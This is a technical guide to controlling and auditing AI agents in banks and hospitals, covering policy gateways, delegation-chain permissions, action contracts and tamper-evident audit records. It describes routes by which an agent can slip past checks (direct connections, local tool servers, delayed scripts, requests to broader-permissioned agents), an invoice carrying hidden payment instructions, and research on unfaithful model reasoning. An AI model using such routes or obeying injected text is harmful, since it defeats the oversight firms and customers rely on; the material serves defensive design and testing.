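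*NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into checks on tool calls. Violations in airline-booking tests fell 25.6-fold, or 12.2-fold with a Llama model. In retail tests, the agents completed at least as many tasks safely as before. The researchers counted only violations of rules they had encoded, so the result doesn't extend to rules too vague for software to check. Telling an agent the limit is still useful, because it then wastes fewer calls on requests that will fail.

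### Three places for the check

An enforcement point can be in a gateway in front of the tools, in the agent platform (the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls), or in the business application that carries out the action.

| Place | Information available there | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The full content of each call, for agents from any vendor | Actions that take another route |
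| Agent platform | The agent's earlier steps, and its calls to local tools | Tools that a developer forgot to connect to the check; agents on other platforms |
| Business application | Current balances and records, for every request that arrives by any route | Valid requests made for a bad reason, such as a misleading document |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) identifies 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which ones each of eight arrangements of controls would check. A gateway alone reliably checks only one route, the calls that the agent sends through it to a remote tool server. The agent can also run a script, start a tool server on its own machine or open a network connection directly. The firm can close some of these routes by blocking direct connections and sending local tool calls through the gateway too.

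Checks in the agent platform cover the actions the platform dispatches, but not a background program that keeps running after the tool call ends. Monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers almost every route an action can take, but its records lack the content of requests, so they could show that a program contacted the payment system but not that it asked for $600.

Platforms often check actions with a wrapper, a piece of code around each tool. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that if a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it runs unchecked and nobody is warned. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that a tool left off the list shown to the agent still needs a check if the agent can call it. The paper's design also filters each tool's results, removing records and fields that the agent has no right to read.

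The business application is the last place to stop a bad request, but many applications restrict users partly by hiding controls on screen. If an application hides the refund button from junior staff but doesn't check the refund request itself, an agent can send that request directly. *AGL-1* therefore requires authorisation checks wherever an agent retrieves data, uses memory or calls a tool, as well as in the user interface.

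A regulated firm should back up its gateway with checks in the application, like the payment system's $500 cap described earlier. *Bounded Agents* (2026) takes the same approach. But copies of a rule can diverge. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives an example in which three teams each maintain a copy and a new threshold reaches only two of them. It proposes generating all three copies from one source file.

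### One decision, carried out in four places

Krti Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, from June 2026, describes the design mentioned earlier, in which one component decides and four existing systems carry out the decision. The deciding component, which Tallam calls the reasoning plane, bases its decision on the agent's plan, its delegation chain, the session history and earlier decisions. It then sends an instruction to each of the other four planes.

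Suppose an agent needs to read a customer's account to answer a complaint. The instructions might be as follows:

- **Network:** allow a connection to the account system, with a cap on the number of requests.
- **Identity:** issue a short-lived credential that covers only this customer.
- **Endpoint:** confirm that the machine running the agent has an approved configuration.
- **Data:** limit the search to this customer's records before the agent retrieves anything.

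The data instruction has to come before retrieval because a filter on the agent's reply can't undo what the agent has already read. This matters in healthcare, where staff should access only the information they need.

All four planes must confirm a sensitive action before it proceeds. For minor actions, the firm may let a slow system confirm afterwards and reverse the action if the confirmation fails.

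#### Seven points at which to interrupt

The architecture allows the control plane to interrupt an agent when it does any of the following:

1. forms a plan;
2. retrieves information;
3. selects a tool;
4. fills in the details of the call;
5. sends the call;
6. receives the result;
7. completes the record of the action.

Stopping an agent early takes less work than undoing its actions. If the refund agent misreads one fee notice and plans to refund forty customers, the control plane could stop it before it opens the first account. Once the agent has sent a call, the firm can only try to reverse the effect.

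Tallam says that all of today's agent platforms allow a check when the agent sends a call, but few allow one when it forms a plan, and support for the points in between is inconsistent. A buyer should therefore ask which of the seven points a product supports. Even with all seven, the check on sending is still necessary, because an agent can depart from a plan the control plane has approved.

#### Six responses beyond allow and deny

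The previous section's rule could allow, review or deny an action. Tallam's architecture has six responses between plain permission and refusal.

| Response | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The action waits for a condition | A payment waits while the engine rechecks permissions that have just changed |
| Escalate | A person or a higher authority decides | A supervisor decides on a $300 refund |
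| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | After reading a confidential report, the agent can't send anything outside the bank for the rest of the session |
| Modify | The control plane rewrites the action | A reference code replaces an account number before a call goes to an outside tool |
| Defer | The action waits until a deadline, then the engine decides again | A transfer waits for a security check on the agent's machine |
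| Roll back | The system returns to an earlier state and reverses what it can | An agent told to tidy a calendar cancels client meetings, and the system restores them |

Under Tallam's definitions, a paused action resumes when its optional timer expires, whereas a deferred action goes back to the engine. A bank should therefore defer payments or pause them without a timer.

Modifying an action is safest when the change removes data. If the engine instead cut a $300 refund to $200 to fit the agent's limit, the customer would receive an amount that nobody had decided she was owed.

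Escalation rules should specify the effect of an action instead of the tool the agent uses. In one of Tallam's examples, a rule requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside the firm. The agent adds an outsider to a meeting instead, and the calendar invitation reveals the same information. A rule about sending information outside the firm would cover both actions. At the bank, a rule based on effects would treat a refund, a goodwill credit and a fee waiver alike, since all three give the customer money.

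Tallam adds that this prevents an agent from splitting a large refund into small ones, but that is true only if every payment needs approval. If the agent can make payments of up to $200 without approval, the bank still needs the running totals described earlier.

### An agent's authority is the overlap of its chain

An agent with a valid credential may still follow instructions from the wrong person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an email inbox as both a tool that agents use and a source of text from strangers. If an agent follows instructions in an email, the sender is in effect using the agent's permissions. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a two-agent version, in which an agent that lacks a permission sends a request to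 one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate.

Tallam's defence is to limit each agent to the permissions that everyone in its delegation chain has:

*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

*K*₀ is the set of permissions held by the person who started the task, and *K*ₙ is the set held by the agent about to act. The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets, so *K*\* contains only permissions found in every set. Expired permissions don't count, and an agent that delegates work can make a permission expire sooner but not later. Each party signs the permissions it passes on, so later changes to the chain can be detected.

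Suppose a clerk at the bank asks a planning agent to process a supplier's invoice. The planning agent reads the invoice and passes the payment to a payment agent, which has broad permissions because it serves the whole bank.

| Permission | Clerk | Planning agent | Payment agent | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay approved suppliers | Up to $5,000 | Up to $2,000 | Up to $50,000 | Up to $2,000 |
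| Change a supplier's bank details | No | No | Yes | No |
| Read staff salaries | Yes | No | No | No |

The invoice includes a claim in tiny print that the supplier has a new bank account, with an instruction to update the details and pay $48,000 today. The planning agent treats this as part of its task and passes it on. If the bank checked only the payment agent's permissions, both actions would go through. Under the overlap rule, both fail because the clerk can't change bank details and the chain can pay only $2,000, so the bank doesn't have to recognise the text as malicious.

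The rule limits the damage but doesn't detect fraud. If the hidden text contained an instruction to pay an approved supplier $1,900 for work the supplier never did, the rule would allow the payment. Preventing that requires a different check, such as matching the invoice to a purchase order.

The overlap can also be too narrow if the bank defines permissions as access to systems. The clerk probably has no login for the payment network, so comparing system access would block every payment. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) avoids this by basing the check on what the person is entitled to cause. A user may be entitled to cause a payment without having any banking authority. The table therefore lists outcomes such as "pay approved suppliers" instead of logins.

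Another weakness is that Tallam's chain records the permissions each party had when it delegated the work and doesn't update them. If the clerk delegates a task at 9:55 with permissions that last an hour, and the bank suspends her at 10:00, the chain could still authorise payments until 10:55. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that permission changes during a task must interrupt the agents. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) likewise calls for a new evaluation when a security event affects another part of the chain, even if every credential is still valid. For payments, the engine should check both the recorded permissions and the current ones.

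### What Tallam measured

Tallam built the deciding component and tested it with simulations of an agent and the other four planes. For all 5,000 random delegation chains, the component's calculation of the overlap matched the formal definition. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegating party didn't have.

With 32 rules, a decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and 99 percent of decisions took less than 20 microseconds. Chains with four links took 4.9 microseconds and chains with one link took 11.0, so other factors evidently affected the timing more than chain length did at these lengths. In separate tests, the component's evidence records always allowed a sound, if incomplete, reconstruction of simulated workflows.

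Tallam also replayed some of the attacks from the paper. After an agent read confidential data, the component narrowed that agent's permissions before it could send anything outside. The component also refused a write by an agent that hadn't received permission to make it.

These results show that the software follows its specification and makes decisions in almost no time. Tallam did not test the architecture against a live agent benchmark, but suggests AgentDojo, which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests, as a basis for doing so. Until someone runs such a test, nobody knows how many real attacks the full architecture would stop or how much legitimate work it would block.

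### Contracts written by the application

The checks so far apply to requests that an agent has composed fairly freely. A *typed action contract* instead limits what the agent can request. The application's developers write one for each operation they want to make available. It specifies the inputs and their format, the permission the user needs, the checks on the data and the function that carries out the operation. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built a system in which the model can request only these operations and cannot access the database directly.

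A refund contract could accept only a complaint number and the identifier of one fee entry. The bank's application would look up the amount, refuse entries it had already refunded and pay the account that was charged. The agent couldn't ask for $600 or name another account, because the contract would have no field for either. It also couldn't split an invented $900 claim into five refunds of $180 unless the ledger contained five such fees. It could still refund a fee the bank had charged correctly.

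In Sohail and Haider's system, the application offers the model only the operations the current user may perform. When the model requests one, the system checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same validation it applies to staff requests. If a request to update "John" matches three clients, the system returns all three and asks the user to choose. The user must confirm sensitive or multi-step work before it runs.

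The researchers tested this on 25 tasks in a client management application. They ran each task once with the full system and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off.

| Measure | Full system | Three checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed a person after the first request | 8 | 0 |
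| Average time per routine action | About 6.0 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

In the two unsafe cases, the agent attached a note to the wrong client and applied data to a client it had misidentified. The application's own access controls couldn't stop either error, because the user had permission to edit both clients and the data were in the right format. They did stop three unauthorised actions and three attempts to reach another workspace's data.

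Surprisingly, the agent completed more tasks with the checks on. Most of the difference came from seven tasks with ambiguous names or several steps. The agent completed five of these with the full system and none without the three checks. Asking which John the user meant clearly helped. The multi-step failures are harder to interpret because the unconstrained system sent its actions in rapid succession, and better sequencing might have fixed that without requiring anyone's approval.

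The experiment was small, and Sohail and Haider were testing their own system. Even if the 25 tasks were a random sample, finding no unsafe actions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent. The researchers reply that permission filtering is enforced by code, so repeating a test wouldn't change its result. That is a fair point about filtering, but it doesn't apply to ambiguous names, where the full system asked for clarification in only three of four cases. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Their claim that the full system was 13.5 times faster than manual work relies on industry estimates, because they didn't time any people.

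Contracts also take work to write and maintain. Missing default values in one contract caused five validation failures in a row before the developers fixed it. A bank that rents its software may need the supplier to write the contracts.

### Other routes and outages

An agent can skip a check if it can reach the tool by another route. *Governed MCP* (2026) counted 59 routes between agents and the system they ran on, and found that checks covered 43 of them. An earlier version of the paper claimed complete coverage of 123 routes, but the author withdrew that claim. A buyer should ask for a similar list of routes before accepting a vendor's claim that its product checks everything.

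The best remedy is to make routes around the gateway useless. If only the gateway has a credential for the payment system, a script that contacts that system directly can't issue a refund. *Stop Means Stop* recommends having the operating system force network traffic through the check, so that safety doesn't depend on developers remembering to add the check to every tool. This covers emails and payments, but actions through local files or programs need further restrictions.

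A check also needs a rule for outages. A system *fails open* if actions continue when the check is unavailable, and *fails closed* if they stop. Tallam's architecture fails closed by default. So does Sohail and Haider's permission filter, which withholds an operation if its permission check produces an error. In *Bounded Agents*, the system also denies an action if it can't store evidence of that action.

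Failing closed is right for payments but can cause harm elsewhere. If a hospital's agent warns nurses about dangerous test results, blocking a warning may be worse than sending it unchecked. The hospital should decide which types of action to block when checks are unavailable, and have staff ready to take over the blocked work. For example, it might let warnings through but block changes to prescriptions.

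Timeouts need a rule as well. Suppose the bank pays a refund but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again. Both requests are within the rules, and the customer receives the money twice. The bank can prevent this by giving each intended refund a unique number and having the payment system ignore repeats.

### Delay and rules that are too strict

Deciding whether to allow an action adds almost no delay, but the other steps in a check can. Tallam estimates that issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds, a live check on a machine takes up to hundreds of milliseconds, and classifying individual records may take seconds. If each check added 50 milliseconds, a task with 20 tool calls would take one second longer. At the 1.5 seconds per check that Sohail and Haider measured, it would take 30 seconds longer. A customer waiting in a chat would notice that delay, but it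 would matter little for an agent working overnight. Running the policy engine close to the agent and reusing recent decisions reduces the delay, but reusing a decision may allow an action after the bank has withdrawn permission for it.

Strict rules slow work down and can also lead staff to bypass them. If the engine wrongly blocks 2 percent of legitimate calls, and the errors are independent, a task with 20 calls has about a 33 percent chance of hitting at least one. Staff who face these blocks every day have a strong incentive to find a way around them. They might paste customer data into an unapproved assistant, or ask an administrator for a broader credential as a temporary fix. The firm would then have less control over what its agents do, despite its stricter rules.

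Tallam proposes measuring the share of legitimate actions the system blocks and the share it escalates to people. The escalation rate should have a target range, because very few escalations may mean that risky actions are passing unchecked. Some loss of useful work is normal. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted text from directing an agent's actions. An agent using CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent.

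More informative refusals also make an agent less likely to work around a rule. When a request in Sohail and Haider's test lacked an email address and phone number, the full system named the missing fields and the agent asked the user for them, which took one round. With the checks off, the agent received only a general error, guessed, and needed three rounds. When the bank's engine refuses a request, it should likewise name the rule and the person who can approve an exception, unless those details would help an attacker.

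### Sending forbidden actions through every route

A firm can test its checks by attempting a forbidden action through every route it knows. For the refund agent, that could be a $600 refund to a test account, since the bank allows no refunds above $500. The tester should work in a copy of the live system with the same network rules and equivalent credentials.

| Route | What the tester does | Result needed to pass |
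|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Requests the refund normally | The engine denies it and records the rule |
| Direct connection | Sends the request straight to the payment system with the agent's credential | The network or the payment system refuses it |
| Local tool | Starts an unapproved tool server on the agent's machine and sends the request through it | The request fails before any payment |
| Delayed script | Schedules a program to send the request an hour later | The request fails when the program runs |
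| Another agent | Asks an agent with broader permissions to pay | The engine denies it because of the delegation chain |
| Another tool | Requests a $600 goodwill credit | The engine applies the same limit |
| Outage | Repeats the normal request with the policy engine switched off | The bank pays nothing |

The tester should look for the money in the payment system's ledger, because a request that bypassed the control plane won't appear in the control plane's log. Toyoda and colleagues apply the same principle by comparing a control's records with the operating system's. They classify each action as checked, prevented by something else, or bypassed. The tester should note in the results when something else prevented an action. If only a firewall setting stopped the direct connection, the network team could reopen that route without realising that the refund limit depended on it.

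The test should include a permitted refund of $150 through the gateway, since a system with a broken payment connection would otherwise pass every row of the table. The bank also has to add its own routes, because Toyoda and colleagues' standard set of test actions used only four of their 15 routes, and they worked out the remaining results from the designs. The bank should repeat the test whenever someone adds a tool, changes the network or updates the agent platform. If the $600 reaches the test account, the bank should withdraw the credential that allowed the payment until engineers have closed the route.

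## Building an audit trail that an examiner can use

The control plane makes a decision on every tool call that passes through it, and an examiner may ask about any of those decisions years later. By then the supplier may have retired the model, the bank may have rewritten its rules, and the supervisor who approved the refund may have left. The examiner will have to rely mostly on the records, so the bank should list the questions she will ask and use that list to decide what to record.

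### One record for one refund

An examiner reviewing the $300 refund for a fee the bank had charged twice will want to know who asked for it, which agent and version acted, what the agent had seen, which rule applied, who approved the payment and what changed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record with eight fields that cover these questions: the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval, the action carried out, its effects, the information used, the software versions and the delegation chain. Here is a record for the refund along those lines.

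| Examiner's question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Request | Customer's complaint C-77120, received 12 November 2026, 10:39 |
| | Delegation chain | Daniel Osei, service manager → complaint-sorter-02 → card-refunds-01 |
| Which agent and version? | Agent | card-refunds-01; owner on that day, Helen Brandt |
| | Versions | Supplier's model, release 4.1; bank's instructions, version 12; refund tool, version 3 |
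| What had it seen? | Sources | Complaint C-77120; ledger entries F-5531 and F-5532, with the version and fingerprint of each |
| What did it propose? | Proposed action | Refund $300 to the account ending 4471 |
| Which rule applied? | Rule | Refund policy, version 31, rule 2: above $200 and up to $500 needs approval |
| | Other inputs | Refunds to this customer so far this month: $0 |
| | Decision | Approval first, 10:42:07 |
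| Who approved? | Approval | Priya Nair, supervisor; accepted 10:58:31; signed with her own key |
| | Screen shown | Amount, account and both fee entries |
| What changed? | Action carried out | Refund of $300 to the account ending 4471, sent 10:58:32 |
| | Effect | Payment P-90417 completed, as confirmed by the payment system |
| Is the record intact? | Links and seal | Record 48213; follows handover record 48209; fingerprint of record 48212; control plane's signature |

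The record has to include both the proposed action and the action carried out, even though they are identical here. If a software fault had turned $300 into $3,000, an examiner could see that the agent had requested the right amount. Evidence of the effect has to come from the payment system, because the agent's message telling the customer that the refund is complete doesn't prove that the bank paid it.

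The approval field includes what the supervisor saw. If her screen had shown only the amount and a button, the bank couldn't later argue that she had compared the fee entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, since anyone who can edit a text field can type a supervisor's name into it.

The bank should also record the actions it refuses. Without a record of the denied $600 request, the bank can't show that the limit worked or notice that an agent keeps trying to exceed it.

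In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a record stays open until every system that carries out part of the decision has added a signed confirmation. If the payment system crashes halfway, a reviewer can see that something is unresolved. The links between records also let an examiner distinguish a missing record from an action that never happened. When a record is missing, she can still work out the most the agent could have done. For example, if the missing record is for a refund and the controls capping refunds at $500 were working, the refund can't have been more than that.

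Keeping such records takes little time or storage. In simulations by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each record took about 48 millionths of a second to write and used 512 bytes. At that size, an agent fleet that takes 200,000 steps a week would fill about 5 gigabytes a year, though records that include copies of documents would need far more.

### Logs, traces and evidence

Most firms already store a lot of data about their agents, but they collect much of it for purposes other than auditing. An *operational log* helps engineers keep software running. A *trace* records an agent's steps so that a developer can see where it went wrong. *Audit evidence* lets an outsider establish what happened and on whose authority.

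| | Operational log | Trace | Audit evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | Engineer fixing a fault | Developer improving the agent | Examiner, auditor or court |
| Content | Errors, timings and whatever a programmer chose to write | Model calls, tool calls and results, in order | The same required fields for every action |
| Entry for the refund | Payment service slow; second attempt succeeded | Agent searched transactions, compared two entries and requested a refund | The record above |
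| Later changes | Often possible | Often possible | Detectable |

Tallam argues that labelling a log stream "compliance" doesn't make it evidence, because programmers still choose what goes into it and nothing prevents undetected changes. Ordinary logs also slow investigators down. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent records and searched for them. A text search of an ordinary log for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search for the delegation behind a destructive action returned 13 matches, again with one correct. Searches on structured fields returned only the correct records. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, and they compared their system with plain logging rather than a mature audit product.

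Saving everything isn't enough either. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a system in which agents develop trading strategies. In one test, a language model was given the files from 44 decisions and asked to locate specific pieces of evidence. It found all of them when the files were sorted by stage and linked to each other, 43.2 percent when the same files were unsorted, and 27.6 percent when it had only the final outputs.

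When a firm uses agents from several vendors, someone also has to make their records fit together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents. In a bank with a shared control plane, the team that runs the control plane would be the obvious choice.

### Why the infrastructure should write the record

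An agent that writes its own audit trail can leave things out, either by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of it. *AI agent audit trails*, published by Redpanda, which sells software for capturing such records, compares an agent's account of its actions to testimony from whoever caused the problem. According to Surapani and colleagues, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems.

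The gateway or the business application should therefore write the record, using credentials the agent doesn't have. GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes a test version in which the company's gateway generates the audit events for its coding agents.

To catch actions that bypassed the gateway, the bank could compare the payment ledger with the audit trail every night and investigate any payment that was made under an agent's credential but has no matching record.

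### Why a model's reasons are weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the refund, the model might write, "The two entries have the same date, amount and description, so the second is a duplicate." Research gives an examiner cause to doubt that this was the actual reason for the refund.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often used a hint in the prompt to answer but didn't mention it in their reasoning. It also covers work that found models may keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model's reasoning can appear faithful while omitting factors that mattered, and that how often this happens varies sharply between model families.

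Another method is to ask contradictory questions. If a model answers yes both when asked whether two fees are duplicates and when asked whether they are for separate services, its two explanations can't both describe how it judges fees. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length gave more faithful explanations than other models, but not entirely faithful ones.

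So the written reasoning is useful for deciding where to look, especially on hard tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. But if the complaint also included the sentence "your manager always refunds these for me", the agent might have paid because of that sentence and then written a true statement about matching entries. To check, the bank can rerun the case many times with and without the sentence. If the agent pays in 95 of 100 runs with it and 60 of 100 without it, the sentence affects the agent's decisions, though the bank still can't be sure that it caused the payment in this case.

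Sources disagree about whether to keep an agent's reasoning. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to log it, as did the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form changes between models, it may contain private information, and a supplier's contract may forbid storing it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the reasoning in the trace where the contract allows it, label it as the model's output, and base the audit evidence on what other systems can confirm.

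### Chaining the records

An examiner also needs to know that nobody has changed a record since the control plane wrote it. The usual method relies on a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing even one comma in the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second record with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each record's fingerprint also depends on the previous one. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, who built VeriWeave Govern, write it as

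*h*ᵢ = SHA256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *R*ᵢ)

*R*ᵢ is the current record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the record before it, and ‖ means the two are joined end to end. SHA256 is a widely used hash function.

Real fingerprints are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version works the same way. The chain starts from 0. For each refund, the toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund amount, and keeps the last three digits.

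| Record | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | 7 × 0 + 150 = 150 | 150 |
| 2 | $480 | 7 × 150 + 480 = 1,530 | 530 |
| 3 | $90 | 7 × 530 + 90 = 3,800 | 800 |

Suppose the agent paid the $480 without the required approval, and an employee wants to hide this by changing the amount to $180, which is under the agent's limit. If he edits only the amount, anyone who recalculates record 2's fingerprint gets 7 × 150 + 180 = 1,230, which gives 230 instead of the stored 530.

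He could replace the stored 530 with 230. Record 2 would then look correct, but record 3 would give 7 × 230 + 90 = 1,700 and a fingerprint of 700, not the stored 800. He has to recalculate every fingerprint after a change to hide it.

The toy function is easy to cheat, since a refund of $1,480 in record 2 would also give 530. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute isn't feasible.

#### Keeping the latest fingerprint elsewhere

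If the employee controls the whole store, he can recalculate the fingerprints. He changes record 2 to $180, its fingerprint to 230 and the fingerprint of record 3 to 700. The chain is now consistent, and an examiner who has only the store can't detect the change. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that a hash chain alone can't prevent this. But if the bank's external auditor had received record 3's original fingerprint, 800, on the day the control plane wrote the record, the auditor would see that it doesn't match 700.

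Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these defences by tampering with simulated logs of 10,000 records at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits, missing only the one to the last record, which had no later record to expose it. It also revealed none of the *forks*, in which someone keeps two valid histories and shows a different one to each investigator. Comparing fingerprints with copies published outside the system revealed every fork.

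The outside copy can be very simple. The researchers consider storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits. Parties that agree on a third party in advance can use a timestamping service or a public log. The researchers published fingerprints on a blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 records. That makes sense mainly for organisations that haven't agreed on anyone to trust, which is rarely the case for a bank and its external auditor.

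The bank must also decide how often to send a copy of the fingerprint. If it sends one daily, someone who controls the store can rewrite up to a day's records before the next one goes out. Sending one hourly cuts that to an hour, and the copies take up less than a kilobyte a day.

Chaining protects a record only from later changes. An attacker who controls the system that writes the records can enter a false one, and the chain will preserve it like any other.

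### Replaying a decision

*Replay* means running an old request through the policy engine again, with the rules and inputs that applied at the time. For the November refund, the examiner loads version 31 of the refund policy and enters the amount, the evidence and the customer's earlier refunds from the record. The engine should again return "approval first". If it returns anything else, the record is incomplete or altered, or the engine wasn't working as designed.

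The bank has to keep every version of its rules and the dates on which each was in force. Suppose it raises the refund limit from $200 to $300 in December. The November refund wouldn't have needed Priya Nair's approval under the new rules, and a $250 refund that the agent properly paid alone in December would look like a violation under the old ones.

It also has to save facts that change. The customer had received no refunds that month when the engine made its decision, but her total is now at least $300. An engine that looked up the current total could reach a different answer, so it should use the total in the record.

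Replay works because the engine always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but a language model may not. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) summarises an experiment that ran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. The most capable models gave repeatable results in 50 to 96 percent of cases. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but right only 20 to 42 percent of the time, so a bank shouldn't choose a model for its repeatability alone.

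A supplier can also change the model or the computers it runs on. *ReguSim* (2026), a test of how well agents apply financial rules, therefore doesn't assume that a model will respond the same way when a call is repeated or made on a different date.

The bank should save what the model proposed and use it as an input to the replay. *Reliable Before Profitable* did this and reproduced all 44 authorisation decisions from its organised records, but none from the unsorted files.

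Rerunning the agent itself is still useful for learning how it tends to behave. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that the result depends on whether the agent's tools return the saved data or today's data. Only the saved data recreate the situation the agent faced in November. The paper also distinguishes reaching the same decision from taking the same steps. Comparing only final answers would not reveal whether the agent had refunded the $300 again without opening the second fee entry.

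### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A complete audit trail can become one of the most sensitive databases in the firm. Surapani and colleagues note that it may include personal data, the agent's reasoning and details from access tokens, which make it attractive to thieves. A bank or hospital can reduce this risk in several ways and still be able to explain a decision.

#### References in place of copies

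The refund record points to ledger entries F-5531 and F-5532 instead of copying them. Each reference needs a version number because the source may change. If a hospital corrects a laboratory result after an agent has used it, a reference without a version number would lead an examiner to the corrected value and make the agent's decision look wrong. If the source system overwrites old values, the hospital has to keep an encrypted copy of the value the agent used.

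Fingerprints of short entries can also give information away. There are only tens of thousands of diagnosis codes, so a thief could calculate the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the entry before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

Passwords and access tokens should never enter the record. Tallam's architecture lets the control plane remove such fields just before it seals a record. Nobody may edit a sealed record, and any correction goes into a new record that refers to the old one.

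#### Separate encryption keys

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each record with its own key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. To prove that a record belongs to a batch of 100, the firm discloses seven other fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the other customers.

This protection depends on a master key for each batch. The system calculates the individual keys from the master key, so a court that obtains it can read the whole batch.

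#### Restricted access

Engineers who maintain the control plane rarely need to know why a customer complained, so they can work with timings and error codes. A small group of investigators may open a record's content if they give a case number, and the system should log each time they do. Agents should have no access to the audit trail, since an agent that can search it could retrieve data from every case the bank has handled.

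#### Deletion dates

When a record's retention period ends, the firm can delete its content and keep its fingerprint, because removing the whole record would break the hash chain. An examiner can then confirm that the record existed and that later records are intact, but can't read what it contained.

Destroying an encryption key has a similar effect and also makes any forgotten backup unreadable. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, however, anyone who holds a batch key can recalculate the key for each record in the batch. Deleting one record's key therefore achieves nothing unless the batch key is also destroyed, which makes every record in the batch unreadable. A firm that uses this method should group records that share a deletion date, and it needs a way to suspend deletion when an investigation begins. The researchers don't claim that destroying keys always satisfies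 the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### How many firms can do this now

Surveys suggest that many firms couldn't reconstruct what their agents did, although most of the surveys come from companies with something to sell. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, published *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), and Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, published *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). Pathlock's *Enterprises Are Handing AI Agents Financial Workflows* (2026) is a security vendor's own research. Vendors also paid for two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, one published in February (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) and the other in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents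 Act Out of Scope* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* report on two more.

| Reported in | Who ran or paid for the survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | ISACA | More than 3,400 | 43% were completely or fairly confident that they could investigate and explain a serious AI incident |
| Grant Thornton | Grant Thornton | 950 | 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days |
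| Pathlock | Pathlock | 286 | 48% couldn't trace agents' activity from end to end |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Alliance, paid by Strata Identity | 285 | 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system everywhere |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Alliance, paid by Aembit | 228 | 68% couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's |
| Mascellino | Enterprise Management Associates, for Cequence Security | 202 | Just over 46% couldn't easily produce one agent's complete audit trail for the past 30 days |
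| Radar Digital | Salt Security | More than 380 | 12.5% could consistently track every stage of an agent's work |

The results vary partly because the surveys asked different questions. Tracking every stage of an agent's work is a much stricter test than producing a month of records. Respondents were also judging their own firms, and people who have never tried to reconstruct a decision may not know what is missing. In the survey Aembit paid for, 43 percent said their agents used shared service accounts, which would help explain why so many couldn't tell agents from people.

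Speed is another weakness. When Pathlock asked how long it would take to investigate a questionable action by an agent, only 13 percent of respondents said they could do it in real time and another 18 percent within hours, while 22 percent said they couldn't do it reliably at all.

### A one-hour reconstruction drill

A firm can replace these opinions with a test. Someone who has never worked on the agent, such as an internal auditor from another department, gets one hour to reconstruct one past decision. She may use the audit trail, the saved rules, the documents the record refers to and the fingerprint held by the external auditor. She may not use the agent or ask the people who run it for help.

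The organiser picks a payment at random from the payment ledger, so that payments missing from the audit trail can also be picked. For the refund, the auditor would start with only the payment reference, P-90417.

| Minutes | What the auditor does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Finds the record and names the agent, its version and its owner on that day | No record, or only a shared login |
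| 10–20 | Follows the delegation chain back to a person | The chain ends at an agent or a team mailbox |
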